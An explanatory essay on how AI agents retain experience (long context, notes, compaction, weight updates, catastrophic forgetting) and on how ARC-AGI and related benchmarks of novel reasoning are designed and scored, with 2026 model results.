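Some of these standards are hard for people to meet too. In a common clinical test, young adults hear a list of 15 words five times and typically recall about 11 of them half an hour later, so few would reach 90% after two days.

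GPT-5 scored 0 on all nine. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that current models reset with every new session. A larger model of the same design would therefore get the same score.

The result also depends on what counts as an external tool. ChatGPT could already save notes about its users in 2025. The rule forbids tools such as web search, but it is unclear whether a product's own notes are allowed.

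### Four ways to keep something

Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday that one supplier's invoices always leave out tax, and the agent needs this fact on Friday. The harness can keep the whole conversation in a longer context, save a note and search for it later, or use compaction, which replaces earlier work with a shorter record when the context window is nearly full. The developer can also train the model on Monday's conversation, which changes its weights.

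| Method | What it keeps | What it can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The full text | The oldest text, once the window is full | Processing the history again |
| Searchable notes | Whatever someone wrote down | Unwritten details and notes the search misses | Writing and searching, usually cheap |
| Compaction | A summary | Details that seemed unimportant | Writing a new summary each time |
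| Changed weights | Facts and habits | Exact wording, and perhaps older knowledge | Training and storing new weights |

The computation needed for a long context grows faster than the history does. If each session adds 10,000 tokens and the model reads everything so far once per session, the history reaches 1 million tokens after 100 sessions, but the model will have processed about 50 million in total. Servers can save some of this work by storing earlier calculations.

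Notes take less computation because the harness loads only those that seem relevant. It usually compares the current request with each note and picks the most similar. On Friday, a request to "prepare the quarterly accounts" may not look much like a note about one supplier's tax, so the search could miss the note.

Compaction avoids the search but requires guessing what will matter later. Small losses also add up. If each summary keeps 95% of the important details, only 36% are left after 20 rounds.

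Changing a model's weights lets it use what it has learned without rereading any text, and can change how it approaches a task as well as what it knows. But companies keep costs down by serving many users with one set of weights, and giving each user separate weights would reduce that saving. One remedy Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. For a square table of 16.8 million weights, a typical adapter might add about 65,000, or 0.4%.

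Another advantage of text is that a new model can read the old one's notes, while an adapter made for the old weights will generally not work with the new ones. This matters because, as *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out, companies routinely replace the model behind an agent.

### Why new training can overwrite old knowledge

According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task after another could lose what it had learned earlier. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It happens because different pieces of knowledge share the same weights.

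A network with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. In lesson A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the network already gives. In lesson B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3, but the network gives 1. Training on B raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second weight has no effect on B's answer. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A is 4 instead of 2.

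Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer to both lessons. Training on A and B together would find these weights, but training on B alone does not include a check on the answer to A.

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. Other methods restrict changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, train the new version to imitate the old version's answers, or add new weights and leave the existing ones unchanged. All of these methods have drawbacks. Developers can't replay trillions of tokens after every conversation, so they have to choose a sample, and the model may get worse at anything the sample leaves out. Protecting old weights also leaves the model less capacity to learn new tasks.

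### A fast and a slow learner in the brain

People learn new facts every day without forgetting their native language. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does this with two learning systems. The hippocampus records an event quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other events. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and builds general knowledge in connections that many memories share. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which learns them mixed with older material. In the two-weight example, this amounts to training on both lessons together.

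The case of Henry Molaison fits the theory. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and recall much of his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. A language model without notes is in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because Molaison could still learn some skills, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror. In later experiments on rats, the cortex learned quickly when new information fit what the animals already knew, so the division between fast and slow learning is not strict.

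An agent with a notes file can store new information quickly, but it usually has no process for moving that information into its weights. Many agents instead turn their records into general lessons, still as text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that this can backfire. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or combine their records mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to combine them. The paper recommends storing individual episodes separately from general lessons, much as the brain seems to. But an agent can't rely on records of every episode alone indefinitely, because they keep growing.

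### How much language a child and a model need

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

This exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Llama also learned programming, law and many languages from its training text, and no 12-year-old knows all of these. Children can see and touch what people are talking about, and they get replies when they speak. They also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model's weights start out random.

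The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits developers to 100 million words of training text. Its organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that on the contest's tests, the first year's winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly cover grammar and basic understanding, so ordinary models probably use much of their extra training text to gain knowledge of the world.

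The gap is similar for facts. A person can remember a piece of news after hearing it once, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures.

### Memory systems on the same tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of retaining experience on six kinds of work, including software, poker and disease forecasting. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Table names are obscure, and some prices are in cents, others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent has to discard some of what it learned.

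The group ran each agent with and without its earlier experience and reported the difference as a share of the possible improvement. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

| What the agent keeps | GPT-5.4: gain | GPT-5.4: cost | Claude Sonnet 4.6: gain | Claude Sonnet 4.6: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
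| Searchable memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coding harness with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Notes it updates at each step | 7.8% | $14.30 | 18.2% | $31.50 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notes and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4 the searchable memories gave the same gain as the full history at the same cost. The compaction results are harder to interpret because the coding harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, also have different tools from the other systems.

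The tasks also favour keeping the full history, because each has only tens of problems. After months of work, the full history would no longer fit in the context window.

More memory did not always help. Agents often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback contradicted it. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compares a new memory system with six others on three benchmarks. Most of the systems beat an agent without memory, but some did no better or did worse. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting outdated information as a separate ability, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests it directly. To answer correctly, an agent has to combine information from several conversations and ignore anything that is no longer true.

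### Learning on the job

Experience may save time without improving the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related data-analysis problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and another started afresh every time.

After a quarter of the time, the agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had fallen to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly lower with experience than without it.

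Much of the early lead for agents with experience came from submitting a valid solution sooner, because an agent scored zero until it did. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience than without. An employer would value that head start even if an agent without experience catches up by the end. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little.

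*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in the same job, such as maintaining a chip design, and later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

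These figures don't isolate learning. An assignment averages about 27 requirements, and the agent fails if it misses one. An agent that met each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 58% of such assignments. With a second attempt allowed, Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments and 23% of fifth ones, but the 23% counts fifth assignments it never reached as failures. It passed 70% of the fifth assignments it did reach. The benchmark has no human baseline and did not include a run in which agents lost their memory between tasks.

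Epoch AI compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with an expert human baseline at Earthborne Rangers, a complicated card game. It gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. Only the final fifth of their games counted towards the score. None improved over 30 games, and all scored far below the human baseline of 20 out of 21.

For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with different levels of experience in July and August 2026. They could play for up to 60 hours, in conditions as close as possible to the agents'. The participants came from the benchmark creators' networks and earned bonuses for high scores, so they were probably more motivated than average. The expert baseline measures how well a person can play rather than how quickly a beginner improves.

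*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience*, a 2025 study, compared how eight people and several models improved at word games that reward strategy. The models got better with experience, but more slowly and less steadily than the people. The size of the difference is uncertain because so few people took part.

### Changes since the 2025 score

Agent products now commonly include notes and reusable instructions. Codex and Claude Cowork, for example, let an agent choose what to keep, within set procedures. Hermes Agent, an open-source product from Nous Research, also writes and refines instructions for itself, as *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes.

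If evaluators allowed such notes, a current agent could probably earn many of the storage points. Six of the ten depend mostly on text: preferences, procedures, stories, events, short sequences and sets. Earning those six would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 63. The other four need memories of faces, voices, films or diagrams, which a harness could keep only by saving the images and recordings themselves. These figures are a rough count, not a test result.

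In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters examined its graded answers, worked out why it was failing and edited its own weights without training. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. When the researchers damaged a copy of the model, it repaired itself and recovered more than 80% of its original accuracy on image tasks it had not seen. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or made themselves worse.

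This shows that a model can make lasting improvements to itself after training. That is different from remembering a particular user's cipher or last week's conversation, and one successful edit does not show that a thousand edits would leave older abilities intact. The agents in *Continual Learning Exam* and in the tests by Asawa and colleagues and Qin and colleagues all had fixed weights, so those tests did not measure how well weight changes would work on the same tasks.

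Khoja and Hiscott wrote in 2025 that storage was the one missing ability that would need a breakthrough, while ordinary engineering could probably fix the rest. They thought lasting changes to the weights might solve the storage problem. Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

### Whether notes count as memory

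In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for other people, so the address is part of what he knows. Burnell and colleagues would likewise give an agent credit for a phone number it reliably finds in a file.

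Hendrycks and colleagues think the file hides a missing ability. A notebook can hold an address, but much of what people learn at work is hard to write down. An experienced card player notices a bad position before they can explain what is wrong with it. Someone who had to reread a page of advice before every move would not have the same skill, even if all the advice was correct.

Burnell and colleagues would probably accept much of this, because they also want systems to learn and retain new skills. But they would judge the skill by its results. If an agent using notes kept in a file improved at the card game as quickly as people do, Burnell and colleagues would have no reason to give it a lower score for using them. The models' failure to improve over 30 games would count against them under either view.

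## How tests of unfamiliar situations are built and scored

A test of judgement in new situations needs tasks that neither the test-taker nor its developers could have prepared for. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series, whose third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. In the data its makers published, people finished only 42% of the games they tried, though the makers say that humans score 100%. Other evaluators make tasks new by changing the rules of something familiar.

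### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills takes into account what a system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far its tasks differ from that practice. The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Roughly, each task contributes

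skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. No program can find the shortest length in every case, so in practice evaluators can only approximate the formula.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. If neither knew anything useful beforehand, the first is 100 times as efficient. If both started with knowledge worth 90 games of practice, the totals are 100 and 1,090 games, so the first is only about 11 times as efficient.

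Chollet uses an imaginary program to show how much skill can come from practice data alone. The program stores each situation it has seen with a good move for it, and in a new situation it copies the move from the closest match. With unlimited practice data, it could master any given video game and still be almost useless at anything else. A real example of skill gained from massive practice is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

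*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one. His formula also gives an odd result for judgement, scoring a novice air traffic controller above one with twenty years' experience if they handle an emergency equally well. That makes sense for measuring the ability to learn, but an airport would still prefer to employ the more experienced controller.

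The definition implies that a test's tasks must be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, because a developer who knows a task can build in the solution. People and machines should also start with similar prior knowledge. Chollet took his list of permitted knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, people are born with a few basic expectations, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with a sense of small numbers and simple geometry.

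### Puzzles on a grid

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one easy puzzle, a red shape slides towards a blue one until they touch. Every puzzle is different, so learning the answer to one should not reveal the answer to another.

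This did not rule out shortcuts. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the secret puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful entries searched through huge numbers of possible programs, so nearly half the puzzles may have required computing power more than insight. The organisers also used the same 100 secret puzzles in four contests and gave out about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the answers.

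For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, Chollet and colleagues kept the format but designed the puzzles to resist this kind of search. Many combine several rules. In one, the grid contains coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes. The solver has to discard everything outside the frame, resize the shapes, and put each into its matching hole. People took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a task.

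Developers can still raise a model's score on such puzzles by training it on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a method in which a model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, suspects that this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles used numbers in place of colours and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning referred to the correct colours. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, though it doesn't show how much they helped.

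### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only after the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes one game, ls20, in which the player moves around a map and must transform a symbol before taking it to a matching object. In another, vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach certain heights.

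The designers could use only Core Knowledge, including simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games have codes instead of public names because a name might give away the goal. But people still bring habits from other video games. For example, the first level of ls20 gives the player three lives, which anyone who has played arcade games will recognise. Models have presumably read about such games too, so the design limits prior knowledge but doesn't make it equal between people and models.

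The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each need a 100-line program would be too similar if a single 100-line program could solve both. This test measures how much the games resemble each other, but not how much they resemble the thousands of existing video games.

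The designers also tested the games against random play. In a trial contest in 2025, the winning agent took 255,964 actions, using a simple learning method to predict which ones would change the screen. For the final version, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed a higher rate for tutorial levels, and random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

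| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models over the internet, with some risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation's annual contest |

The private games are harder than the public ones and have little in common with them. The foundation excludes public games from its official scores, and it demonstrated the reason by releasing a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. In official tests, a model gets a short prompt telling it to win, with no added tools or special harness. This is stricter than Burnell and colleagues' rule of testing a system with its usual tools, although a commercial model may use hidden tools of its own. The four leading models tested this way at launch all scored 0.5% or less.

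### Scoring by the number of actions

An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Thinking is free, as are tool calls that don't affect the game. For each completed level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

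Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **2.5** |

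The game score is 2.5/15, or about 17%, although the agent completed 80% of the levels. Without squaring, it would have been 30%. The foundation squares the ratio to separate agents that play nearly as efficiently as people from those that waste many moves. An agent that completes every level of every game but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent could not work out the games or that it took many actions to do so.

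A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In the example, that limit is 10/15, or 67%, and does not change the score. The limit matters only for agents that play some levels more efficiently than the baseline.

The foundation gives two versions of the limit for such agents. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* limits a level's score to 115%, but the printed formula caps the ratio of actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also sets the maximum level score at 1.15, so the lower limit is probably intended. An agent that takes 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 14 on the fifth would score 94% with the lower limit and 100% with the higher one.

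To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. It says this hardly affects scores, which is true for the level itself, since an agent that slow would get at most 4% for it. But the agent also cannot play the later levels. If it needed 60 actions on level 2 and 10 on each of the others, it would score 87% without the cut-off and only 7% with it. An agent that is slow to understand a game but then plays it well could therefore score much lower than its ability suggests.

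The baseline comes from people playing each game for the first time. For each level, the organisers take the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the middle two when there is an even number of players. Until 14 April 2026 they used the second-best player's count, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Suppose four people complete a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 actions. An agent that takes 20 would score 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one. In practice, the new rule and a change to the level cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

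### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%". The organisers kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed all its levels, so the figure means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone did or that a typical person would score 100%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. Members of the public played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The table shows six of the games.

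| Game | Levels | People who played | People who finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All 25 games** | | **342** | **145** | **42%** |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. Some who didn't finish still got a long way. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels, but in sp80, three of the ten best completed only one of the six.

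For the five games that had exactly ten players, the data include how many levels each player completed. Even if all of them had played with perfect efficiency, the limit on scores for unfinished games would have kept their average to about 67%. The true average is probably lower, because some players used more actions than the baseline.

On the other hand, people might have done better if they had kept trying. They had at least 20 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. They earned $5 for each game they finished, so it could make sense to give up on a hard one and try another. The private games are harder than the public ones, so people may finish fewer of them.

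The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose a measure that guarantees a high human score. The baseline comes only from people who completed a level, so those who failed do not affect it. ARC Prize has published its rules and data, so it is not hiding this, but the criticism of the headline is fair. An agent that scores 50% is well below the human baseline but may still be better than many of the people who took the test.

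ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. At least two people solved each puzzle, but across all attempts people solved only 66% of the test grids. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some very hard puzzles will meet this two-person requirement by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, a group of ten still has a 26% chance of including at least two who solve it. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 tested 414 candidate games to find their 135, so there were many chances for a very hard game to pass by luck.

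### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

Inventing 135 games took a studio of designers. Changing the rules of a familiar situation is an easier way to create an unfamiliar one. In 2019, Chollet himself suggested taking an agent trained on one game and measuring how much practice it needs to master variants its developers have never seen.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81, but in base 9 it is 82. A model that understands carrying should get both right, while one that has mostly memorised sums will tend to answer 81 even in base 9. In another task, the knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game, and the model had to say whether a series of opening moves was legal.

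A wrong answer might only mean that the model had misunderstood the new rule, so the group also asked a simpler question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did worse on the altered tasks than on the normal ones. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

All the models, which date from 2023, did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests that familiarity helped them more than similarity to base 10 did. But models that did well on the normal tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the models were both reasoning and reciting.

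The group acknowledges that the altered tasks may be harder in themselves. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key and then convert the note, which takes an extra step. Some of the alterations may also appear in the training data. The group did not test people, but expected that people too might do worse on the altered tasks when time is limited.

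Tests that state the new rule don't measure whether a model can discover it. *Absurd World* (2026), for example, gives a model the rules of an altered game of football and a full commentary on a match, and asks for the outcome. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hides the rules instead. Its 20 text games include one set in an office where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent that relies on what it knows about offices will do badly until it adjusts to the results of its actions.

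Agents play each game five or ten times and keep some record of earlier attempts, which lets evaluators measure improvement separately from skill. If an agent scores 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70, its gain is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two, or 40 points. An agent that scores 90 every time is more skilled but has a gain of zero.

In half the games, details such as the characters or the menu change with every attempt while the rule stays the same, which helps to show whether an agent has learned the rule or only remembers what worked. In one game, the player must work out which dishes a king will accept. In three of its attempts, one GPT-5 Mini agent served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when it repeated the same version of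 a game ten times, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5.

The human score depends heavily on whether it comes from the best player or the average one. Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game. The top score of the best player in each game averaged 84.3 out of 100, while the average for all the students was 43.6. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, scored 81.8, slightly below the best students and far above the average. The agents could use code, but the students could not. On the other hand, the best student in each game was the best of more than 20 people, while the agent's figure averages the top scores from three separate runs.

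### What each design leaves untested

ARC-AGI-3 counts every exploratory move against the agent, so an agent that experiments carefully can score lower than one that guesses correctly. *DiG-bench* (2026) uses discovery games that allow exploration without penalty, up to a step limit. As a check on what the games measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the 70 games with and without the rules. It won 69 with them and 18 without, so most of the difficulty was in finding the rules. A similar comparison on ARC-AGI-3 would show how much low scores are due to failing to understand a game and how much to playing it inefficiently.

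| Design | What the test-taker must do | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Infer a rule from examples | Deciding what to find out, choosing a goal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and the goal by acting | Using specialist knowledge, dealing with people, limiting the cost of thinking |
| Altered tasks with stated rules | Apply a new rule instead of a habit | Discovering the rule |
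| *Learn2Play Bench* | Discover hidden rules over several attempts | Choosing a goal, succeeding at the first attempt |

The ARC-AGI tests also don't test memory of similar cases, which Fitts and his colleagues saw as the main source of judgement. Chollet excluded acquired knowledge so that nobody could score higher by knowing more. A high score is evidence of reasoning about new problems, but it doesn't show that a system can pick the one useful precedent out of thousands. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had yet shown whether success on his puzzles predicted success at anything else.

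## How models went from failing to passing those tests in 2026

In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. Even the lower score is probably higher than an average person's. Better models and harnesses both contributed to the rise, and practice on similar games may have helped.

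### Scores from March to December

ARC Prize launched the test on 25 March. Claude Opus 4.6 led the first results, as Brian Buntz writes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (R&D World, 2026). All scores in the table should come from the 55 semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
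| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | – |
| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard test conditions changed slightly during this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a new version of the prompt, which explicitly invites the model to write notes for later moves.

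The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one score per model, lists GPT-6.2 at the same 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't include the 70.3% or the 81.2%, or show which harness was used.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The semi-private games are harder, so an average person would probably score lower on them. If the estimate is about right, the best models overtook the average tester in September, whichever harness we use.

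Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose sooner. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of them in late 2025, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. But models that did well on the puzzles could still do badly on the games, where GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

### Three kinds of error in May

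ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, examined 160 game runs to find out why the two models did so badly. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had found the action that turns the bucket and the one that applies the paint, but it never combined them, and it scored zero.

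Models also mistook the games for ones they had read about. GPT-5.5 took ls20, in which the player transforms a symbol to match an object, for the arcade game Breakout. In other runs, models referred to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. They wasted moves testing rules from these games.

The third error was to complete a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The game was about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was easy enough to complete by accident. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

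The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and kept to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but did not settle on any. In the game ar25, it identified the central mirror effect, then went on to consider Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the analysis would encourage critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. Some of the errors may instead come from the test conditions. If the software discards a model's reasoning after every move, the model is likely to keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing. This explanation fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus, whose wrong theories lasted from one move to the next. However, the evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct, because its reasoning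 was not available in the ordinary tests and ARC Prize had to use a special mode that asked for more explanation.

### What the harness carries between moves

On 29 July, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to two features of the standard harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so if the record includes one full grid per move, it covers about 42 moves at most, while games can last for hundreds.

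Suppose a model works out on move 20 that a certain key turns a shape, and plans to turn the shape three times and then push it into a slot. If its note records only what the key does, the model has to work out the plan again on move 21. By move 70, the harness may have dropped the moves that revealed what the key does.

OpenAI reran Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old moves instead of dropping them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The published scores don't show how much each setting contributed. The 38.3% also isn't comparable with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored five days earlier, because OpenAI used the easier public games.

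According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves each company's special settings out of its scores to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked some of Claude's features. If it had, the conditions were less equal than intended.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

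| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

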